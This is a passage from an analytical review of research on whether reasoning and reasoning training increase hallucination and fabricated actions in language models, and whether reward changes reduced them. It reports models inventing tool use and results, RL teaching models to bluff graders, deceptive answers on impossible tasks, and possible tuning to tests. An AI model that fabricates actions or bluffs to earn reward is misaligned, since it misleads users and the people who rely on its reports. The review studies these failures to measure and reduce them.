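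Most of the lost abstentions turned into denials. For example, Qwen3 32B with thinking on replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give no protection. The armor exists and gives four points of protection. On *PhantomBench*, denying that something exists is always right, so the same habit would look like honesty. When Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions, their finding about thinking changed. Thinking may therefore make a model more likely to reach any verdict, including that something doesn't exist. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar result. Qwen3 models asked to judge whether statements were hallucinated answered "uncertain" less often with thinking on, and caught more of the hallucinations.

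### Two effects that move separately

The seemingly contradictory results of Zhao, *HalluWorld*, *PhantomBench* and Gekhman fit together if thinking affects both the accuracy and the answer rate in the equation above. Thinking improves what a model can retrieve or work out, and much of that gain comes early. It also makes the model more or less willing to commit to an answer, depending on the model, its training and the instructions.

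Each test reflects a different mix of the two effects. Gekhman and colleagues measured whether models could find the right answer, so their results show the benefit of reasoning but don't penalize guessing. In *PhantomBench*, models have nothing to recall except whether a thing exists, so its rates otherwise reflect only willingness to guess. Most *HalluWorld* questions have a definite answer in the material supplied, so willingness has little effect, which explains why GPT-5.5's rate in the grid rooms hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues measured both effects and found that accuracy flattened while willingness kept shifting. The pairs on AA-Omniscience look similar, since accuracy nearly always rose with reasoning while the tendency to guess rose in some pairs and fell in others.

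On this account, thinking should do the most harm when a model has little relevant knowledge, has several plausible answers available and is pushed to continue, as at the highest effort settings. It should do the least harm when the model has stored the fact but it is hard to retrieve. The three Claude puzzles in *HalluWorld* remain an exception, because the models could have worked out the answers but did worse when they thought.

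## Does training a model to reason make it fabricate?

Training a small open model to reason can make it fabricate. In several experiments from 2025, models rewarded only for correct answers to solvable problems became less likely to admit that a question had no answer, and more likely to invent the output of a tool they didn't have. One team prevented most of the loss of caution by changing a tenth of the training problems. Some reasoning models also recall facts better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Nobody has published an experiment that isolates the effect of reasoning training on fabrication in a frontier model.

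### Comparing finished models

Yao and colleagues compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning relatives on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions. Both tests were closed-book, and Qwen3-32B graded the answers. The table groups the models by training recipe and shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the range across pairs in brackets:

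| Training recipe | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +1.8 (+0.6 to +4.7) | +2.8 (+2.2 to +4.0) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −2.1 (−3.8 to +0.6) | −18.5 (−29.9 to −5.6) |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −2.6 (−5.0 to +0.1) | −4.0 (−16.0 to +1.7) |

The last recipe is usually distillation, which means training a model on the written-out reasoning of a stronger one. Models with the full recipe gained accuracy on both tests in every pair, while most of the others lost accuracy. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost the most, answering 15.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for its base model.

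Yao and colleagues found two failure patterns in the wrong answers. In some, the model repeats the same mistaken idea until it reaches its length limit. When asked for a line from *House of the Dragon*, one model wrote the same quotation over and over and never answered. In others, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. One model concluded that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, then answered Fred Hager. Repetition accounted for 15% to 18% of the wrong answers from DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, and about 6% of those from a model with the full training recipe. Contradictions were rarer, at 4% to 5% for DeepMath-Zero and 1% for the other model.

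Loops and contradictions can't explain all of DeepMath-Zero's loss of accuracy on TriviaQA. It scored 20 points below its base model and failed on 66% of the questions. Even if every loop and contradiction had replaced a correct answer, they would account for only about 12 of the 20 points. The loops also aren't really fabrications, since the model never gives an answer. Yao and colleagues count them as hallucinations because their measure is accuracy.

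They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. They asked each question ten times and used the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 after the full recipe, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 in the distilled Qwen3-14B. Poorer calibration could plausibly lead to more confident mistakes.

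Their further claim, that partial recipes erase information about uncertainty from inside the model, is much weaker. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether it would answer correctly, but the table of the classifier's accuracies appears to contain a mistake. Nine of the ten accuracies are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores, and one is 15.5%, when random guessing would get about 50%.

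The study's main weakness is that it compares finished models from different developers, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Of the four pairs with the full recipe, only one compares a reasoning model with a base model. The Qwen3-32B pair is one model with thinking on and off, so it doesn't measure the effect of training, and the other two pairs rely on sibling models. Developers also tend to use the full recipe for their flagship products, while they usually make models with reinforcement learning alone as a step towards producing training data. The gap between recipes may therefore partly reflect how much work went into the rest of the training.

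The study counts against the explanation that a model forgets facts in proportion to how much training changes its weights. DeepMath-Zero's weights changed far less than those of the other three models Yao and colleagues measured, but it still lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

### Questions with no answer

A model can also fabricate by answering an unanswerable question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains, which includes asking for the missing information or pointing out a false premise.

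AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on unanswerable math and science questions, although they were more accurate on the answerable ones.

The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models learned to reason from written examples alone, without reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues included the same DeepSeek model in their fine-tuning-only group, which also did badly. The result is better evidence about distillation than about reasoning training in general. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded the answers. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but that check used answers from two non-reasoning models.

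Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the models' reasoning after about 4,000 tokens, but that limit probably didn't cause the poor abstention. When they raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, abstention didn't improve on one set of math problems and fell on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

The reasoning models' chains of thought often contained signs of uncertainty, but the models then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally detect when a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. If so, the models still have information about their uncertainty, but the training has made them less likely to decline to answer because of it.

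Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning by testing Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose during fine-tuning and during training on preferred answers, then fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning on math problems and on instructions that a program can check. The 70-billion-parameter version gave consistent results.

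This comparison is fairer than the others because the control is the same model just before its last training stage. Tülu's developers had also trained it on examples from one of the benchmark's datasets, but that can't easily explain why abstention later fell. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward caused the drop. On a math problem with a known answer, "I don't know" earns no reward, while a guess might earn the full reward.

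### The "hallucination tax"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this explanation by using reinforcement learning to train four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But all the problems were solvable, and only a correct answer earned the reward.

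After this training, all four models' refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell on all three tests, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. One problem gives the average of the numbers left after someone erases one from a row of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. Shi and colleagues had deleted the information about where the row starts. A model with the ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

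Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to refuse 70% of the word problems even before the training, so the training did not cause most of its overconfidence. The measure is also narrow, because a refusal counted only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box, and "cannot be determined" counted as a hallucination. If training partly changed how the models phrased their refusals, their caution fell less than reported.

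Shi and colleagues repeated the training with the same starting models and method, but replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%, and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions instead of 9%. Its accuracy on five math tests fell by 0 to 7 points. The smallest model hardly changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

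So reinforcement learning on reasoning problems doesn't have to make a model answer everything. Whether it does depends on what is rewarded. It is less clear whether the models learned to judge what they know, as Shi and colleagues suggest, because the factual test contained only unanswerable questions and accuracy was tested only in mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have done just as well.

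### Tools that don't exist

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) looked at fabricated actions instead. It used two tests built around 296 software tools. In both, the model never has the tool it needs and should report this.

In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a specific tool, but the model has none. Asked to find a restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the distractor test, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Calling that tool, inventing a better one and answering directly all count as hallucinations. The researchers had removed requests that a model could answer from memory. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses and agreed with people in the vast majority of the cases the researchers checked.

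In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that require tools. Its hallucination rates on both tests rose steadily as its task score improved. ReCall-7B, a model trained with this method, hallucinated in 90% of the no-tool cases, compared with 35% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and in all of the distractor cases, compared with 55%.

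That might only show that a model rewarded for calling tools learns to call them everywhere. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that require no tools. Its math accuracy rose, and so did its hallucination rates on both tests.

Reinforcement learning might have increased hallucination even without reasoning. To check, the researchers compared training runs of Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in whether the model reasoned before answering. They concluded that the rise was tied more closely to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. They also ruled out a broader decline in instruction-following as the explanation.

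Finally, they tested existing models. Each cell gives the hallucination rate for the version without reasoning, then for the version with it:

| Models | No tool | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
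| Qwen3-4B, Instruct → Thinking | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct → Thinking | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, Instruct → Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Some of these increases could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B's rise on the no-tool test is four requests out of 296. But the rates rose on both tests in all seven pairs. If reasoning made no difference, all seven would move in the same direction about one time in 64. The pairs have the same weakness as those of Yao and colleagues, since most differ in more than reasoning. For example, DeepSeek made its distilled 7B model from a math version of Qwen2.5-7B, not from the Instruct model in the table.

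Whether DeepSeek-R1's training made it hallucinate more than V3 depends on what a test measures. In a comparison by Yao and colleagues, R1 was almost five points more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA. But it invented tool use more often, and Vectara found unsupported statements in its summaries more than three times as often as in V3's. R1 seems to be better at recalling facts but worse at holding back when it lacks information.

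Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. The GSM8K training barely changed its internal representations of math problems, which stayed above 0.9 in similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. For requests involving tools, the similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They suggest that reasoning training disrupts the model's handling of tools as a side effect. But in the model trained on tool tasks, the representations of math and tool inputs shifted by similar amounts, and hallucination still rose. An uneven shift therefore can't be necessary for the effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully explain the cause.

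### Do the matched runs meet the survey's standard?

None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues checked met their standard for showing a trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability. Their survey supplied 34 of the sources, and further searches the other 24. They cite *The Reasoning Trap* as evidence of "action failures" but leave it out of their table of representative candidates.

The paper's matched runs isolate the cause well, which most studies fail to do. Both runs start from the same model and differ only in the thinking step. On the no-tool test, reasoning and non-reasoning models also get the same system prompt. On the distractor test, the prompt for reasoning models includes an instruction to think before calling functions, and the other prompt doesn't, so part of any difference in results could come from the prompt.

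The standard also requires the run with thinking to end up better at reasoning than the run without it, not just better than the model both started from. This is probably true for math, where thinking usually helps, but a higher score on the training task alone would be a narrow measure of reasoning ability.

The runs do not establish the other outcome that Yu and colleagues require, a loss of factual reliability, because a model that pretends to look up a restaurant may be no worse at recalling facts. This gap matters less for the broader question of fabrication, since an invented address is still a false statement that the model presents as fact.

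The statistics also fall short of the standard, which requires a confidence region that covers both changes together. Yin and colleagues do not appear to have calculated one, decided in advance how large a gain or loss would count as meaningful, or repeated the training with different random seeds. With 296 requests per test, each rate has a standard error of up to three percentage points, and two training runs can also produce different results for reasons unrelated to thinking.

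The matched runs are therefore good evidence that training a small model to think before answering can increase one kind of fabrication, but they don't show that this training makes the model less accurate about real-world facts.

Yu and colleagues think it is plausible that rewards push models towards answering, and they describe an experiment to test this. Researchers would randomly assign different rewards to copies of one model, keep the data, training budget and evaluation the same, and repeat the experiment with several seeds. The matched runs by Shi and colleagues come close to this design, but they changed a tenth of the problems as well as the rewards.

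### From small models to frontier models

Size alone probably doesn't remove the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. In the tool tests, reasoning was associated with more hallucination even in Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But the increases were much smaller in large models, ranging from 2 to 9 points in the three largest pairs, compared with 40 and 24 points for the distilled 7B model. The large effects in small models are therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning training affects a frontier model.

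There is less evidence from the leading companies' models. On AbstentionBench, GPT-4o had one of the best average scores, and o1 beat it on some datasets but not overall. OpenAI later reported that gpt-5-thinking abstained correctly more often than o3. Since both are reasoning models, this shows that a developer can improve abstention while keeping the reasoning. It doesn't show how much the reasoning training had worsened abstention.

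The biggest obstacle to generalising these results to frontier models is the choice of training problems. Yin and colleagues used grade-school math, and the ordinary runs by Shi and colleagues used only solvable competition problems. Frontier developers train on much broader, unpublished mixtures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they train their models to hallucinate less. In the matched runs by Shi and colleagues, changing a tenth of the problems moved one model's refusal rate by 77 points. Because the effect is so sensitive to the mixture, results from training on math alone can't predict even its direction in a frontier model.

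## What did developers change in training after mid-2025, and did it cause the fall?

OpenAI rewarded GPT-5's reasoning model for admitting when it couldn't complete a task, and this is the most likely cause of the large fall in fabricated actions after o3. Experiments on small open models also show that changing the reward can sharply reduce false statements of fact. But in the largest commercial models, better recall sometimes mattered more than greater caution. The evidence about these models is indirect, because their developers mostly compare finished products that differ in many ways.

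### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published a theory of why models hallucinate and why later training doesn't stop them.

According to the theory, the errors begin in pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contain no mistakes. The proof assumes the model is well calibrated, as they argue models usually are at that stage. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid the errors.

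Later training could teach models to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may grade "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

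Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Let *t* be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering beats abstaining when

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 .$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* > *t*.

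For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and ordinary right-or-wrong scoring corresponds to a threshold of zero.

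Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. They also propose adding such thresholds to the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing. A vague request for caution may not be enough. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

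### Replies to the argument

The theory covers all language models, so by itself it doesn't explain why o3 hallucinated more than o1. Kalai and colleagues even give an example in which reasoning helps. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Reasoning can fix errors like this, but it can't supply a birthday the model never learned.

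Scoring a model is also different from training it. In a summary of the paper, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations." Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes a reward used in training, which changes the model, from a benchmark, which influences which models developers release. The two overlap when developers train on a benchmark's questions, as researchers often do with the math problems in GSM8K. Reasoning training usually rewards right answers to problems like these, so the incentive to guess probably affects reasoning models more directly than the theory requires.

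In *Incentives or Ontology*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole approach, arguing that no reward can teach a model when to abstain. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, only continues patterns in text, must always produce some continuation, and has no internal representation of what it knows. In their experiments, they eliminated false answers by adding an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails.

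This objection doesn't show that training can't reduce hallucination. "I don't know" is also a continuation, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it from patterns in training data. Their experiments show that an external check can work, but not that training can't. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were true, and a reward could teach a model to use that sort of signal. The objection is stronger against a claim that training could remove every hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that some hallucination is unavoidable and that scoring that rewards guessing adds to it.

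Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* warns that the user experience would suffer badly if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. But the right abstention rate depends on the questions and the threshold. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on about half of SimpleQA's hard questions, and ChatGPT can usually search the web instead of abstaining. Still, fear of annoying users is a plausible reason for a company to make its flagship model less cautious than its small ones.

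### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's most specific account of its training changes is in the GPT-5 system card. The card says OpenAI trained the models to "browse effectively for up-to-date information" and to hallucinate less when relying on memory, since many developers use them without a browsing tool. It doesn't describe the data or rewards for either kind of training.

OpenAI gives more detail about fabricated actions. It explains that reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff, because a bluff that fools the grader earns a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and "rewarded the model for honestly admitting it can not complete the task." Some were coding tasks that were too large or required hardware or network access that the model lacked. Others depended on a tool that OpenAI had disabled or made to return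 errors. In the rest, OpenAI had removed something essential from the user's request, such as an image.

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the rate of deceptive answers fell by 64% to 90% on the three tests that resemble these tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions, the rate of failing to abstain fell by only 16%. This roughly fits the explanation that the new reward caused the improvement, but mainly on similar tasks. GPT-5.2 later got worse again on missing images, which also fits. However, AbstentionBench may just be harder to improve on.

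In the same card, OpenAI gives stronger evidence for a different change, a new way of training models to handle potentially dangerous requests. It tested that change in "internally controlled experiments" as well as by comparing products. For hallucination and deception, it reports only comparisons with older models.

Anthropic's description is more general and could apply to almost any recent model. *Claude Fable 5* describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic also trains Claude to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but this hasn't made each new model more cautious than the last, as Mythos 5.1 showed.

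The best clue to Google's training is how its models behave. The AA-Omniscience results suggest that Google trained Gemini 3.1 Pro to guess less, but they can't show how.

### Training runs that differ only in the reward

Researchers can control the reward much more tightly in small open models. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions. They tested two rewards, both of which gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 1 for a wrong one. Abstaining also lost 1 point under the first reward, but scored 0 under the second. By Kalai's formula, this second, three-level reward favours answering only when the model is more than 50% sure.

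The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so training favors neither. The three-level reward scores the abstention higher, so it becomes more likely. But if the group contains an abstention and a correct answer, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely.

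The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with abstentions calculated as the remainder:

| Model and training reward | From memory | With retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32 / 53 / 15 | 38 / 54 / 8 |
| Llama, right or wrong | 37 / 63 / 0 | 52 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama, three levels | 31 / 21 / 49 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
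| Qwen, before training | 23 / 61 / 16 | 39 / 47 / 15 |
| Qwen, right or wrong | 29 / 71 / 1 | 48 / 50 / 2 |
| Qwen, three levels | 19 / 13 / 69 | 38 / 15 / 48 |

This is good evidence that the reward determines how much a model guesses. When the models answered from memory, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy but almost eliminated abstention, and both models made more errors than before training. The three-level reward cut errors to less than a third of that level, but accuracy was 6 points lower for Llama and 10 points lower for Qwen than with the right-or-wrong reward. Qwen also became much less useful, since it declined to answer more than two thirds of the questions.

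The models seem to have learned something about what they know, not just to refuse more often. On a set of questions that almost no method got right, Llama trained with the three-level reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them wrongly. On GSM8K, where Llama already did well, the three-level version abstained on only 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. This partly answers a doubt about the experiment by Shi and colleagues, whose models might have learned to refuse all factual questions.

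The researchers also tried rewarding abstention with −0.5 or +0.5 points instead of 0. A reward of 0 gave the best score, but that score was right answers minus wrong ones, so it also counted an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 against 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how useful an "I don't know" is to the user. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

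These experiments start from ordinary instruction-following models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They show that a developer could reduce guessing this way, but not that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did.

### Rewarding facts in long answers

A biography has no single right answer to reward, and a model writing one can leave out a doubtful detail and still answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025, introduces a reward for such open-ended answers.

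Chen and colleagues first tested two reasoning models on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. On average, web searches supported 44.7% of claims from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% from the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. The share was 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 32B. QwQ's average answer contained more supported claims than Qwen2.5's, 27 compared with 22. But R1 gave fewer supported claims than V3, so extra correct detail can't explain its lower precision. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers neglect factuality when they train reasoning models on math and code.

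They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about factual questions. First, the model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, with its reasoning, and they fine-tuned it on the most accurate ones. Next came reinforcement learning on 4,000 more prompts. If an answer contains *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, its reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, B ,$$

where *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original Llama model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much the last two matter.

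The relevance term is there because models can score well on the other terms with largely irrelevant answers. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but most of it was not about Wildes.

These are the results with different parts of the reward switched on, averaged over the six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's:

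| Reward for | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

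Chen and colleagues present a reward with three parts, precision, detail and relevance, but the headline gain of 23.1 points comes from the version that rewards only precision and relevance. That version's answers contain half as many unsupported claims as the original model's and 23% more supported ones, so the improvement doesn't come from saying less. Adding a small reward for detail produces a few more supported claims but also two more unsupported ones.

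The final model reasons and the original doesn't, so the experiment shows that a model can become more factual while learning to reason, but not how much of the gain comes from reasoning. As in OpenAI's tests, automatic checkers did all the grading, which weakens the evidence. Chen and colleagues used different models to run the checks in training and in the final test, but the method was the same, and no people verified the results. The model may therefore have learned partly to write claims that pass this kind of check.

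### Is calibrated abstention the missing piece?

Ravikumar argues in a September 2026 paper that models lack calibrated abstention, which means declining to answer when their chance of being right is too low. The paper draws on tool experiments by Yin and colleagues, a study in which models had to rewrite sensitive passages, and a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem is that a system that always answers, and reasons consistently when someone rephrases a question, must hallucinate infinitely often on some kinds of problem, including some in basic arithmetic.

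The theorem adds less to the case for calibrated abstention than it seems to, because Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models are consistent enough for it to apply. The rewriting study is mainly about safety policies, not missing knowledge. The case rests mostly on the evidence that training for right answers discourages models from declining to answer.

Ravikumar mainly proposes that benchmarks score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, report abstention rates, identify problems where abstaining is correct, and measure calibration. To show what this would change, the paper rescores eight models' published results on SimpleQA. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, OpenAI's o1-preview comes first. With a penalty of 2, it drops to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet comes first, despite getting only 5.7% of the questions right and abstaining on 75%. A model that never answered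 would beat all eight under both penalties.

Penalties alone can therefore give the top rank to a model that answers almost no questions. Ravikumar proposes publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that a hospital and a novelist could each choose the ranking that suits them, and adding a separate measure of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

It is harder to establish whether benchmark reform is necessary. GPT-5 came out before Kalai and colleagues published their proposal, so it improved without the reform they wanted. Ravikumar accepts that training has helped, but conjectures that it works only where a model recognises its own uncertainty. Ravikumar claims that reform is necessary, but says that an error rate below 10% on a test of tasks that are impossible in the model's situation, without any change in scoring, would refute this.

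Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't meet that condition, because the test consists of factual questions and its scoring already penalises wrong answers. Argon's result may even be an example of better scoring leading to better behaviour.

### Other explanations for the fall

**More abstention or better recall?** AA-Omniscience makes it possible to separate the two, because

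$$\text{error rate} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}.$$

The hallucination rate hardly changed from o3 to GPT-5.5, so almost all of the fall in errors came from better recall. Accuracy barely changed from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro or, on SimpleQA, from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, so in both cases errors fell because the newer model guessed less.

**Larger or better pretraining** is the obvious explanation for GPT-5.5's better recall, but training can also improve how well a model retrieves facts it has already stored. Calderon and colleagues found that even strong models often fail to retrieve such facts. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by testing which facts a model has stored before and after reasoning training. Better pretraining can't easily explain why gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors without becoming more accurate.

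Browsing may have reduced GPT-5's hallucinations on ChatGPT prompts, but it can't explain any of the improvement in closed-book tests. OpenAI could measure how much browsing helped by running every model on the same prompts with search on and off.

Shorter answers explain only a small part of the fall in hallucinations from o3 to gpt-5-thinking on ChatGPT prompts, and none of the fall on tests with one short answer per question. They could matter more for GPT-5.6 Luna. Asking the old and new models for the same number of claims would show how much of the improvement doesn't come from shorter answers.

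**Tuning to the tests** is the hardest explanation to rule out, for both OpenAI's deception tests and AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1 has new questions, so Argon probably didn't memorise the answers, but it may have learned to be cautious when a prompt looks like that test. Testers could check this by asking Argon the same questions in ordinary conversation, without telling it that abstaining is better than being wrong.

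Testers could also check this by asking a model the same questions with Kalai's threshold *t* set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. If the model can judge its own confidence, it should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and more than 90% of its answers should be right at the highest setting. A model that has only learned to decline certain kinds of question would change its behavior much less.

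To find out whether the new rewards caused the fall, a developer would have to run the kind of experiment Yu and colleagues describe, with and without the reward for honesty. The TruthRL experiments were roughly of this kind, but used two small models. OpenAI's controlled experiments on dangerous requests suggest that it could run one on a current model.
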